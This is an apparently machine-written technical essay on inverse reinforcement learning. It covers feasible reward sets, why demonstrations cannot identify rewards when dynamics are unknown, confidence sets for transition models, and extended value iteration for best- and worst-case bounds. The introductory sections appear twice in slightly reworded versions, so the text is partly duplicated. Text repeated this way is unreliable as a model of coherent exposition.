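# Worst-case and best-case environment models for bounding rewards inferred from demonstrations

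## What demonstrations and partial data leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. An observer has trajectories, meaning the states that this agent, called the expert, passed through and the actions it took there. The observer looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour was the best available. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people are uncomfortable describing what they want from a task and much more comfortable demonstrating it. Unlike a copy of the behaviour, a reward function also helps to explain the expert's choices, and an engineer can use it to train another agent when the environment has changed.

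Whether a choice was the best one available depends on where the rejected choices would have led, which an observer who has only recordings may not know. The observer could guess a single plausible model of the environment, or keep every model that the data do not rule out and find the highest and lowest value of each candidate reward across them. The model that gives a reward its highest value is the best-case model for that reward, and the one that gives it its lowest value is the worst-case model.

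### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a number of stages H, called the horizon. At stage h, the agent picks an action a in its current state s, receives a reward r_h(s, a), usually between −1 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition model, also called the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the stage and the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

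A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each stage. Its return is the total reward it collects on average from the starting state. For comparing single actions there are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is what the action pays now plus the average value of the state it leads to, if the agent follows its policy from there on:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s')$$

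V, the value of a state, is the average Q-value of the actions that the policy plays there, and it is zero after the last stage. The calculation therefore runs from the last stage to the first. The Q-value of every action depends on the transition model, including the Q-values of actions the agent never takes.

A two-stage example shows what follows from that. In the starting state s0, the expert takes action a1, which gives a reward of c and leads to state s1. The alternative, a2, gives a reward of 0 and leads to state s2 with probability q and to s1 otherwise. At the second stage, the agent receives a reward of 1 in s2 and 0 in any other state, whatever action it takes. The expert is like a driver who always takes the ring road and never the side street that may lead to a shortcut.

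The expert's return is c. An agent that plays a2 instead collects nothing at first and then 1 with probability q, so its expected return is q. The expert's choice is optimal exactly when c is at least q. The value c is part of the reward, which the observer wants to test, and q is part of the environment.

### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, which the field has faced ever since. They used a heuristic to choose the reward in the set that best separates the observed policy from other, worse ones. Many later methods also choose a reward from this set, but by a different rule.

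*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) puts off choosing a single reward and studies the whole set of candidates, called the feasible reward set. A reward belongs to this set if every action the expert plays has a Q-value equal to the value of the state, and no other action has a higher one. The paper imposes this condition in every state, including those the expert never visits.

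For an observer with nothing but recordings that is an awkward demand. Suppose that in s2 one action paid 1 and the other 0. To apply the condition there, the observer would have to know which of them the expert would take in s2, and the expert has never been in s2. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, replaced the condition with one on the return alone. Their feasible reward set contains every reward r for which

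$$J(\pi^E; r, p) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; r, p)$$

where J is the return and π^E the expert's policy. They prove that this amounts to requiring optimality only in the states and stages that the expert reaches. What the expert would do elsewhere drops out. What could be earned elsewhere does not, since a2 is a poor choice in s0 only if the best that s2 has to offer does not make up for c.

The new set is larger than the old one, or equal to it when the expert visits every state at every stage. I think the change is substantive, and a theorem in the same work shows why it is hard to avoid.

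## What demonstrations and partial data leave undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The agent is called the expert, and the record consists of trajectories, which are the states the expert passed through and the actions it took there. An observer uses them to look for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, under which the expert's behaviour was the best available. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people are uncomfortable describing what they want from a task and much more comfortable demonstrating it. Unlike a copy of the behaviour, a reward function also helps explain the expert's choices and lets an engineer train another agent when the environment has changed.

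Whether a choice was the best one available depends on where the rejected choices would have led, which an observer who has only recordings may not know. The observer could guess by filling in a single plausible model of the environment, or could keep every model that the data do not rule out and find the highest and lowest value of each candidate reward across them. The model that gives a reward its highest value is the best-case model for that reward, and the one that gives it its lowest value is the worst-case model.

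### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process with a finite horizon. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a horizon H, which is the number of stages. At stage h the agent is in state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). These probabilities make up the transition model, also known as the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the stage and the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. At each stage the agent collects a reward r_h(s, a), usually between −1 and 1.

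A policy gives the probability of each action in each state at each stage. Its return is the total reward it collects on average from the starting state. For comparing single actions there are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is what the action pays now plus the average value of the state it leads to, if the agent follows its policy from there on:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s')$$

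V is the value of a state, which is the average Q-value of the actions the policy takes there. V is zero after the last stage, so the calculation runs backwards from the last stage to the first. The transition model is part of the sum that gives the Q-value of every action, including those the agent never takes.

A two-stage example is enough to show the consequence. In the starting state s0, the expert takes action a1, which gives a reward of c and leads to state s1. Action a2 gives a reward of 0 and leads to state s2 with probability q, and otherwise to s1. At the second stage, s2 gives a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, and every other state gives 0. The expert is like a driver who always takes the ring road and never tries a side street that might lead to a shortcut.

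The expert's return is c. An agent that plays a2 instead collects nothing at first and then 1 with probability q, so its return is q. The reward is compatible with the expert's behaviour exactly when c is at least q. The value c is part of the reward the observer wants to test, and q is part of the environment.

### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem they called degeneracy, which the field has faced ever since. To choose from the set, they used a heuristic that favours rewards separating the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. Many later methods also choose a reward from the set, but by a different rule.

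*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies the feasible reward set and defers choosing a reward from it. A reward belongs to this set if every action the expert takes has a Q-value equal to the value of the state, and no other action has a higher one. The paper imposes this condition in every state, including those the expert never visits.

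For an observer with nothing but recordings that is an awkward demand. Suppose that in s2 one action paid 1 and the other 0. To apply the condition there, the observer would have to know which of them the expert would take in s2, and the expert has never been in s2. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, replaced the condition with one on the return alone. Their feasible reward set contains every reward r for which

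$$J(\pi^E; r, p) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; r, p)$$

where J is the return and π^E the expert's policy. They prove that this amounts to requiring optimality only in the states and stages that the expert reaches. What the expert would do elsewhere drops out. What an agent could earn elsewhere does not, since a1 is the right choice in s0 only if c makes up for the best that s2 has to offer.

The new set contains the old one, and the two coincide when the expert visits every state at every stage. A further theorem in the same work applies when the recordings miss at least one state at every stage. In that case, only almost constant rewards are certain to satisfy the old condition whatever the missing transitions and expert choices are, and hardly any goal worth inferring has such a reward. From the second stage on, all the expert's actions at a given stage must have the same reward, every action in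 an unvisited state must have that reward too, and no other action may have a higher one.

More recent work lets the analyst choose the states where optimality must hold. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines the feasible set relative to any given set of states, both for experts who randomise and for experts who always pick a best action.

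### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even an observer who knows the dynamics perfectly cannot read the reward off the behaviour. A constant reward, which pays the same for everything, makes every policy optimal and so fits any expert whatever. It is only the most obvious member of a very large family. Metelli and colleagues gave an explicit formula for the whole family in 2021, and for a finite horizon Metelli and colleagues write it in this form:

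$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)$$

The rewards that make the expert optimal in every state are exactly those built from a number V for each state at each stage and a penalty A for each action. V is zero after the last stage, and A is zero for actions the expert plays and nonnegative for the rest. Apart from any limits on the size of rewards, these are the only constraints, so there is one free number for every state and stage, plus one for every action the expert never plays.

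In the two-stage example, V is c in s0, 0 in s1 and 1 in s2. For a2 the formula gives 0 = c − q − A, so the penalty A is c − q. The penalty cannot be negative, so c must be at least q, which is the same condition as before.

Which of these rewards the observer ends up with matters little for imitating the expert in the same environment, provided the reward makes the expert's behaviour strictly better than the alternatives (the constant reward does not). It matters a good deal for use anywhere else. If the observer knows that q is 0.3, rewards with c = 0.4 and c = 0.9 both fit. In a new environment where q is 0.6, an agent with the first reward switches to a2 and an agent with the second stays with a1, and nothing in the demonstrations favours either reward. As Metelli and colleagues noted in 2021, watching the expert play an action shows that the action is optimal, but not how much worse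 the others are. Their guarantees for transfer therefore assume that every reward feasible in the old environment is feasible in the new one, which excludes the case just described. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, under every model in a wide class of models of how experts behave, the behaviour is too ambiguous to guarantee that a learnt reward has the right optimal policies once the dynamics change.

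Watching the expert in several environments can shrink the family. If the observer could vary q, the expert would switch from a1 to a2 as q passed c, which would reveal c. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this idea by letting the observer choose the dynamics under which the expert acts. The family also shrinks if we assume that the expert randomises in a known way, playing better actions more often, because the action frequencies then indicate how much worse the alternatives are. This still leaves an arbitrary function of the state undetermined, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds assumptions about the structure of the reward (sparsity, low rank) to remove this ambiguity.

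Without such extra evidence, one has to choose among the candidate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proposes penalizing rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, then selecting the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known or assumed to be much worse. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't provide evidence that the chosen reward is correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the members of the feasible set as equally plausible and warn that an algorithm that returns the wrong one may fail in the application. In practice, enforcing a margin also requires a value for q, since a2 falls short by c − q in the example.

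### Unknown dynamics

So far the feasible set has had an exact boundary. With q = 0.3, for example, the set includes a reward with c = 0.4 but not one with c = 0.2. An observer who does not know q does not know where the boundary is. The transition model appears in the explicit formula only in the sum over next states, but through that sum it shifts the whole set.

How serious this is depends on why the observer is ignorant. If the observer has seen an action a limited number of times, the estimate of its consequences is rough, and the resulting error in the inferred rewards is correspondingly limited. Metelli and colleagues (2023) prove that similar problems have similar feasible sets. They measure the mismatch between two problems, ρ, by the differences in their transition probabilities and in which actions the expert plays, with more weight on early stages. Every reward in one set then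 has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most 2ρ/(1+ρ) at any point. An observer who can sample any action in any state can therefore get as close as desired to the true set. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to H³ and to the number of actions, and at most with the square of the number of states.

This reassurance holds for rewards that may depend freely on state, action and stage, but it can fail for narrower classes. Metelli and colleagues consider a case where the reward depends on the state alone and both actions lead to state X or state Y with nearly equal chances. If the expert's action is slightly more likely than the other to reach X, then X's reward must be at least as high as Y's. If it is slightly less likely, X's reward must be at most as high. Two almost identical models therefore allow sets of rewards that are far apart. They present this as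 a weakness of recovering the set through an estimated model, not as proof that such rewards are impossible to learn.

Recordings alone often provide no estimate of a quantity, rather than a rough one. The expert never plays a2, so the recordings provide no estimate of q, and more recordings of the same expert would not change that.

### Why infinite data do not settle the question

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) turns this observation into a theorem. The observer has trajectories from the expert and behavioural data, which are trajectories from a second policy that may be more varied. The observer wants to estimate how far the expert's return falls short of the best achievable return under a given reward; a shortfall of zero means the reward is compatible. The theorem states that no algorithm can do this in general, even with infinitely many trajectories of both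 kinds. The proof needs only two environments and a second policy that explores no more than the expert does.

Take the two-stage example with c at least 0 and below 1. In one environment q = 0, so that a2 always leads to s1. There the best achievable return is c, the expert attains it, and the reward is compatible. In the other environment q = 1, so that a2 always leads to s2. There the best achievable return is 1, the expert falls short by 1 − c, and the reward is not compatible. (Lazzati and colleagues use a reward that pays 1 for either action in s0. Only the difference between the two actions counts, so theirs is the case c = 0, with shortfalls of 0 and 1.)

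Both policies always play a1, so the recordings in both environments repeat the same sequence, s0, a1, s1. Any algorithm therefore receives the same input in each. If it answers "compatible" with probability x in the first environment, where that answer is correct, it also does so with probability x in the second, where it is wrong. It is right with probability x in the first and 1 − x in the second, and at least one of these is at most 1/2. Numerical estimates have a similar limit. Any number differs from at least one of the two true shortfalls by at least (1 − c)/2, so in at least one environment the estimate is off by at least that much with probability at least 1/2. Both results hold for any number of trajectories.

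The expert's choice of a1 shows only that c is at least q for the true reward, which doesn't determine either value. A competent driver presumably has a reason to avoid the side street, and perhaps the reason is that the shortcut does not exist. But the behaviour is consistent with either a low q and a modest c or a high q and a higher c. To conclude that q is low, one must already trust a value of c, which is what is being tested.

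Some rewards remain decidable under the theorem. If c is 1 or more, the reward is compatible for every q, and if c is negative, it is compatible for none. Outside knowledge can also help, since an observer with good grounds to think that q is at most 0.2 can accept any reward with c above 0.2. The proof rules out a method that works without such grounds.

Knowing the expert's policy in every state does not remove the problem. Lazzati and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that an observer with this knowledge, who has to learn only the dynamics, still cannot learn the feasible reward set as a whole, in the same sense. Their proof for the newer definition of the set requires that the data miss some state that a policy could reach. Missing data about a state that no policy can reach does no harm, because no return depends on that state.

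Since the data cannot determine a single transition model, Lazzati and colleagues replace the exact feasible set with two sets that the data do determine. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every model consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. There are usually infinitely many consistent models, but extended value iteration, a backward calculation much like the one for Q-values, finds the extremes without checking each model. The observer must first decide which models count as consistent.

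## Deciding which transition models the data allow

The observer judges a reward against a set of transition models. If the set leaves out the true model, the observer can confidently reject the expert's real reward, and if it admits almost any model, nearly every reward stays undecided. How to choose the set depends mostly on how much behavioural data the second policy supplies and on whether the states are few enough to count.

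### With unlimited data

With infinite behavioural data, the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities for every triple of state, action and stage that the second policy visits with positive probability. These triples are the policy's coverage, and the data contain nothing about any others. Lazzati and colleagues therefore treat two transition models as equivalent when they agree on every covered triple, even if they differ elsewhere. Their consistent set contains every model equivalent to the true one. In the two-stage example, where a2 leads to the valuable state s2 with probability q, this set allows only the true value of q if the second policy sometimes plays a2, and any value from 0 to 1 if it never does.

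"Free" means that an action outside coverage may lead to any state with any probability. For example, an untried side street could take the driver instantly to the far side of the city. An observer who knows this is impossible can add that knowledge as a stated assumption, but it does not come from the data.

No method can certify a reward outside the sub-feasible set without risking error. By the definition of that set, such a reward fails under some model in the class. That model would generate exactly the same data, so the method would also certify the reward when that model is the true one, and would then be wrong. Lazzati and colleagues use this argument to prove that the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets built from the class are the tightest bounds that the data can determine.

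Coverage in this sense includes triples that come up once in a million trajectories, which few real datasets would contain. The same work suggests that the observer treat any triple with a visiting probability below a threshold as unseen. The class of allowed transition models then grows and the bounds are no longer the tightest, but they remain correct. The number of trajectories needed depends on the threshold instead of on the rarest triple.

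With finite data, the simplest approach is to treat the observed transition frequencies as exact. IRLO, the first of the work's two algorithms, does this. Its bounds converge to the correct ones as the data grow, but until then they can be wrong in either direction. If a2 has led to s2 in 30 per cent of trials but the true probability q is 0.35, an observer who trusts the frequency will wrongly certify a reward with c = 0.32 as compatible.

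### An L1 ball around the frequencies

The second algorithm, PIRLO, keeps every model that lies close enough to the observed frequencies. It measures closeness by the L1 distance, the sum over next states of the absolute differences in probability, and requires for every observed triple that

$$\sum_{s'} \left| p'_h(s' \mid s,a) - \hat p_h(s' \mid s,a) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\beta(N)}{N}}$$

$$\beta(N) = \ln\frac{4Z}{\delta} + (M-1)\,\ln\!\left(e\left(1+\frac{N}{M-1}\right)\right)$$

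Here p̂ is the observed frequency and N is the number of times the triple occurs in the behavioural data. Z is the number of covered triples, M is the largest number of states the second policy reaches at any one stage, and δ is the error probability the observer accepts. In practice the observer takes Z and M from the data.

The formula comes from a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies and the true probabilities. This divergence measures how surprising the data would be if a given model were true. Pinsker's inequality converts the bound into an L1 distance. The first term of β spreads the permitted error over all the triples. The 4 appears because the proof also needs three other conditions to hold, including that the data contain every covered triple at least once. If the rarest covered triple appears in 1 per cent of trajectories, meeting that condition takes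 about 615 trajectories for the numbers used below.

The two-stage example has six covered triples when the second policy tries everything: two actions in s0, then two in each of s1 and s2. At most two states are reachable at a stage. With δ = 0.05 and 30 successes in 100 trials of a2,

$$\beta(100) = \ln 480 + \ln(101e) \approx 6.17 + 5.62 = 11.79, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 11.79}{100}} \approx 0.49$$

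s1 loses any probability that s2 gains, so the L1 distance counts each change twice, and q can differ from the observed frequency by at most half the radius. Here q lies between about 0.06 and 0.54. With 3,000 successes in 10,000 trials, β is about 16.38, the radius is about 0.057, and q lies between about 0.27 and 0.33. A hundred times as much data narrows the range by a factor of 8.5 rather than 10, because β grows slowly with N. At an observed frequency of 0.3, the ball excludes no value of q until there are about ten trials.

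With probability at least 1 − δ, balls of this width contain the true probabilities of all covered triples at every sample size at once. Coverage at every sample size matters to anyone who looks at the data more than once. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who keeps sampling, recomputes an ordinary confidence interval each time and stops once it is narrow enough. This amounts to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. For a single unknown probability, they show that under some stopping rules the final interval excludes the true value with probability one. They find this mistake in most earlier work in their field.

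An observer who has a fixed dataset and constructs the set only once does not need this protection and can use a smaller radius. For S states and A actions, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) gives a common choice, the square root of (2/N) ln(SA·2^S/δ). In the example, this radius is 0.37 at 100 trials, so q lies between 0.11 and 0.49.

### Probability intervals

Instead of limiting the total error, the observer can bound each probability separately. The result is an interval Markov decision process, which, as Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, define it, has a lower and an upper bound for every transition and admits all distributions that respect the bounds and sum to one. The data enter as a series of coin tosses: each time the action occurs, it either leads to a given next state or does not. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*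 (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives each interval a half-width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

where γ is the error allowed for that one transition. Dividing the total error equally among all transitions ensures that the true model lies in the set with the promised probability. Six triples with two possible next states each make 12 transitions, so γ is 0.05/12 and the half-width at 100 trials is 0.176. By coincidence ln(2/γ) is again ln 480. For two next states the L1 formula differs from this one only by the second term of β, which is mostly the price of a guarantee at every sample size.

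*Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey, calls Hoeffding's bound very conservative in practice. One reason is that the formula gives the same width whatever the observed frequency. The Clopper–Pearson method uses the binomial distribution directly and gives tighter bounds, especially for rare outcomes. If a2 has never led to s2 in 100 trials, Clopper–Pearson puts q at 0.06 or less, Hoeffding at 0.18 or less, and the L1 ball at 0.24 or less. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson in all its experiments because of these tighter bounds. Wilson intervals, a popular alternative, are narrower still, but they can miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows, especially when it is near 0 or 1. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which estimates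 how often a sensor misreads a state, accepts wider intervals to avoid this problem.

Intervals make it easy to add outside knowledge, since an observer who knows that q is at most 0.2 can lower its upper bound to that value. They work less well when an action has many possible next states, because every probability can be off by its full margin at once. The total permitted error can then grow in proportion to the number of next states, while the L1 radius grows roughly with the square root of that number.

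Neither method can exclude a transition just because it has not happened yet. Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite sample rules out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability, unless the observer knows which transitions are possible or knows a minimum probability for those that are. Over an infinite horizon, such a transition can make the bounds useless, because an agent that can keep trying will eventually reach a state even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. With a fixed number of stages, the effect is limited. Moving a probability of 0.001 from one next state to another changes an action's value by at most 0.001 times the gap between the best and worst continuation.

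L1 balls and intervals are both rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action vary independently of those for other states and actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how this makes the worst and best cases tractable.

### Credible sets and ensembles

An observer with experience of similar environments can use it to build a Bayesian credible set. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over transition models, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. In the usual procedure, described in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019), the observer draws many models from the posterior, averages them, and fits a ball around the average that holds the required share of the draws. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) looks for the smallest such ball and finds that it can be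 much smaller than a Hoeffding set when the prior is informative, though it takes more computation because its size has no closed-form formula.

The gain comes mainly from the prior. With a flat prior and 100 trials, the credible interval for q is hardly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson one. If the prior is equivalent to 200 earlier trials with the same frequency, the interval shrinks to between 0.23 and 0.37. The earlier trials help only if they describe this street, because the guarantee is conditional on the prior. A 95 per cent credible set contains the true model with probability 0.95 for someone who accepts the prior, but it may exclude the true model far more often in an environment to which the prior gives low probability.

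The ranges for q at an observed frequency of 0.3, with a total permitted error of 0.05, are as follows.

| Consistent set | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, valid at every sample size | 0.06 to 0.54 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Hoeffding intervals | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Credible intervals, flat prior | 0.19 to 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.31 |

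With 100 trials, the L1 ball leaves a reward with c = 0.5 undecided, while the other sets certify it. With 10,000 trials, the choice of set makes no difference for this reward.

All of this assumes that the same states recur in the data. When states are camera images or lists of joint angles, almost every count is 0 or 1, and Lazzati and colleagues leave such problems to future work. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data and treated as a sample of plausible models. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty by the spread of the networks' average predictions. They test this measure on a choice between two slot-machine arms, one of which is never pulled in the data. The networks agree closely about the familiar arm and disagree roughly ten times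 as much about the other.

That is good evidence that disagreement can reveal where the data are missing. It is much weaker evidence that the true model lies within the range of the networks, which has no guarantee comparable to the confidence guarantees above. Networks with the same architecture and training data can share a mistake. The highest and lowest values across five or ten networks also tend to understate the real range, because the sample is small. Ni and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the ensemble instead of taking its extremes, but averaging affects how well the resulting policies perform and does not bound a reward's value. I don't think an ensemble is enough by itself for an observer who wants to call a reward certainly compatible.

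### What the expert's trajectories add

The expert's recordings rule out some transition models that behavioural data alone would allow. If the expert's action could lead to some state, the expert would sometimes reach it. PIRLO therefore requires that in every state the expert has visited, the expert's action leads only to states the expert reaches at the next stage.

In the example, the expert plays a1 and always arrives in s1. With the extra constraint, the expert's return is exactly c. Without it, 100 behavioural trials of a1 that all ended in s1 would still allow a1 to lead to s2 with probability up to 0.24, and the expert's return could be anywhere from c to c + 0.24.

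The constraint assumes that the expert's recordings are complete, which they may not be. Suppose a1 leads to s2 in 4 per cent of cases, and the second policy has played a1 10,000 times and reached s2 400 times. There is a 44 per cent chance that none of twenty expert trajectories reaches s2, so the expert's recordings may well show only s1. In that case, the constraint sets the probability of reaching s2 to zero, but the L1 ball requires it to be at least 0.011, so no model satisfies both. Lazzati and colleagues call this an annoying corner case and fix it by letting the expert's action lead to any state that appears in the expert's recordings at the next stage or that has followed the same action in the behavioural data.

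An empty set is at least easy to notice. If the true probability had been 1 per cent, with 100 arrivals in 10,000 trials, the ball would have included zero, and the unrepaired constraint would have produced a usable set that excludes the true model. The repair also works here, but it cannot help if neither dataset contains the transition. To avoid that case, the observer needs enough expert trajectories. By the paper's bound, about 135 would be enough in this example to observe every state that the expert reaches at least 4 per cent of the time. A triple that is never visited in the behavioural data is a milder problem, because the set does not restrict its probabilities.

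### Sets too wide to say anything

Bounds can always be made correct by making them wide enough. As Lazzati and colleagues remark, a method that certifies no reward and excludes none is always right. Their guarantees therefore require the estimated bounds to be both correct and close to the best ones the data permit.

Even the best bounds can be nearly useless when coverage is poor. Suppose the observer has only the expert's recordings, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The data then cannot rule out that an untried action leads to the best possible next state, so the expert's action is optimal under every model only if its immediate reward is at least as high as that of any alternative. The observer can therefore certify only reward functions that give the expert's action the highest immediate reward in every state the expert visits. These functions cannot describe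 someone who accepts a loss now for a gain later, such as a driver who pays a toll to save an hour. Inverse reinforcement learning is then not much better than copying the expert's actions, a result that has been called a "bitter lesson".

Data on alternative actions resolves this problem, and even a little helps a lot. If the observer knows where one alternative leads, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, then at least one certifiable reward function assigns the alternative a higher immediate reward than the expert's action.

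If the set of transition models is too wide, the observer will notice as soon as they use it. The highest and lowest values of most rewards will be far apart, so the observer can certify or exclude hardly any reward of practical interest.

### Sets that exclude the truth

A set that excludes the true model can still be narrow and lead to firm conclusions, and more data of the same kind make it even narrower. Every confidence guarantee above assumes that the recorded trials are fair draws from one fixed set of probabilities. This assumption can fail in at least three common ways.

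Behavioural data can give the wrong transition probabilities when a hidden common cause influences both the choice of action and its outcome but does not appear in the recorded state. Suppose the shortcut is open on 30 per cent of days, and the recorded drivers listen to traffic news that the data omit. They take the side street on 70 per cent of the open days and 20 per cent of the closed ones. The side street therefore leads to the shortcut in 60 per cent of their trials, and an observer with 10,000 trials estimates that this probability, q, is between 0.57 and 0.63. For an expert who does not hear the news, q is 0.3. If the expert's true reward has c = 0.4, staying on the ring road is optimal, but the observer will wrongly reject that reward as certainly incompatible.

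A set that allows for the radio must be much wider. These drivers take the side street on 35 per cent of days and reach the shortcut on 21 per cent. On the other 65 per cent, they stayed on the ring road, and the shortcut could have been open on all of those days or none. Without any assumption about why the drivers chose as they did, q therefore lies between 0.21 and 0.86, and more trajectories will not narrow that range.

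The observer can rarely detect hidden causes from the width of a set of transition models or from its fit to the data that produced it. The observer can look for an action whose outcomes in supposedly the same state differ between the expert's recordings and the behavioural data, or between drivers. The best check is to run trials in which someone picks the action at random. If an outcome's frequency is 0.3 in those trials but 0.6 in the original ones, the original trials were not a fair sample of the action's outcomes.

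Drift is easier to catch because splitting the data by date exposes it. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the standard learning methods assume one fixed model behind all the data. If q was 0.1 for the first 5,000 trials and 0.5 for the next 5,000, the pooled frequency is 0.3 and the L1 ball allows values of q from 0.27 to 0.33, a range that contains neither true value. The two halves analyzed separately give ranges of 0.06 to 0.14 and 0.46 to 0.54. Letting the probabilities depend on the stage does not help, since a stage is a position within a trajectory and the change happened between trajectories.

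The observer may also have chosen the wrong class of models. For example, the recorded state may merge situations that behave differently, such as weekdays and weekends, or the networks in an ensemble may be unable to represent a sudden jump. If next-state frequencies depend on how the agent arrived in a state, the state leaves out something relevant. If all the networks in an ensemble err in the same direction on held-out trajectories, that suggests the model class is wrong.

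What the observer cannot count on is a shortage of compatible rewards, since the constant reward remains compatible even under a badly wrong set.

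## Computing the best-case and worst-case models

Given the consistent set of models, extended value iteration finds a reward's highest and lowest value across that set. A reward's value under a model is the best return that any policy could achieve from the starting state in that model. Computing each extreme takes one backward pass through the stages and little more computation than solving one ordinary decision process.

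### A pass through the stages

The pass starts at the last stage, where the value of a state is the highest reward available there. The observer then goes back one stage and does the following for every state.

1. Rank the possible next states by the values that the previous round produced.
2. For each action, start from the observed frequencies and shift probability towards the top of the ranking as far as the consistent set allows.
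3. Average the next-state values with the new probabilities and add the action's immediate reward. This gives the action's best-case Q-value.
4. Give the state the highest of these Q-values, record the probabilities chosen for each action, and go back another stage.

For the worst-case model, step 2 shifts probability towards the bottom of the ranking instead. Step 4 stays the same, which is easy to get wrong: the environment is as bad as the set allows, but the agent still takes its best action in it. If 𝒫_h(s, a) is the set of distributions allowed for an action, the two passes compute

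$$\overline V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ r_h(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal P_h(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\overline V_{h+1}(s') \Big]$$

$$\underline V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ r_h(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal P_h(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\underline V_{h+1}(s') \Big]$$

At the end, the two values of the starting state are the extremes, and the recorded probabilities make up the two models. To find the range of one policy's return, such as the expert's, an observer replaces the maximum over actions with the average over the actions that the policy takes.

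### One update in numbers

Suppose an action has led to three next states, worth 10, 4 and 0, in 20, 50 and 30 per cent of trials respectively. If the action's immediate reward is 0, its value at the observed frequencies is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.0.

If the set is an L1 ball of radius 0.2, the observer can move 0.1 of probability, which is half the radius. Moving it from the state worth 0 to the state worth 10 raises the average to 5.0, and moving it the other way lowers the average to 3.0.

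Suppose the set consists of the intervals [0.1, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.5]. The observer first gives every state its lower bound, which uses 0.5 of the probability, and then distributes the remaining 0.5 from the top of the ranking. The state worth 10 receives 0.3, which brings it to its upper bound, and the state worth 4 receives the other 0.2, so the average is 6.0. Distributing the remaining probability from the bottom instead gives an average of 2.6. Jafarpour and Coogan (2023) write this procedure as a closed formula in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*. In the best case, every state above a certain place in the ranking gets its upper bound, every state below it gets its lower bound, and the state at that place gets what is left.

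For an action that nobody has tried, the observer can put all the probability on one state.

| Consistent set | Worst-case probabilities | Lowest value | Best-case probabilities | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 ball, radius 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Intervals | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 6.0 |
| Action never tried | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 10 |

With a larger L1 ball, the lowest-valued state may have less probability than the observer is allowed to move. If the radius is 0.8, the observer may move 0.4, but the state worth 0 has a probability of only 0.3, so the remaining 0.1 comes from the state worth 4. The best-case probabilities are then 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the action is worth 7.6.

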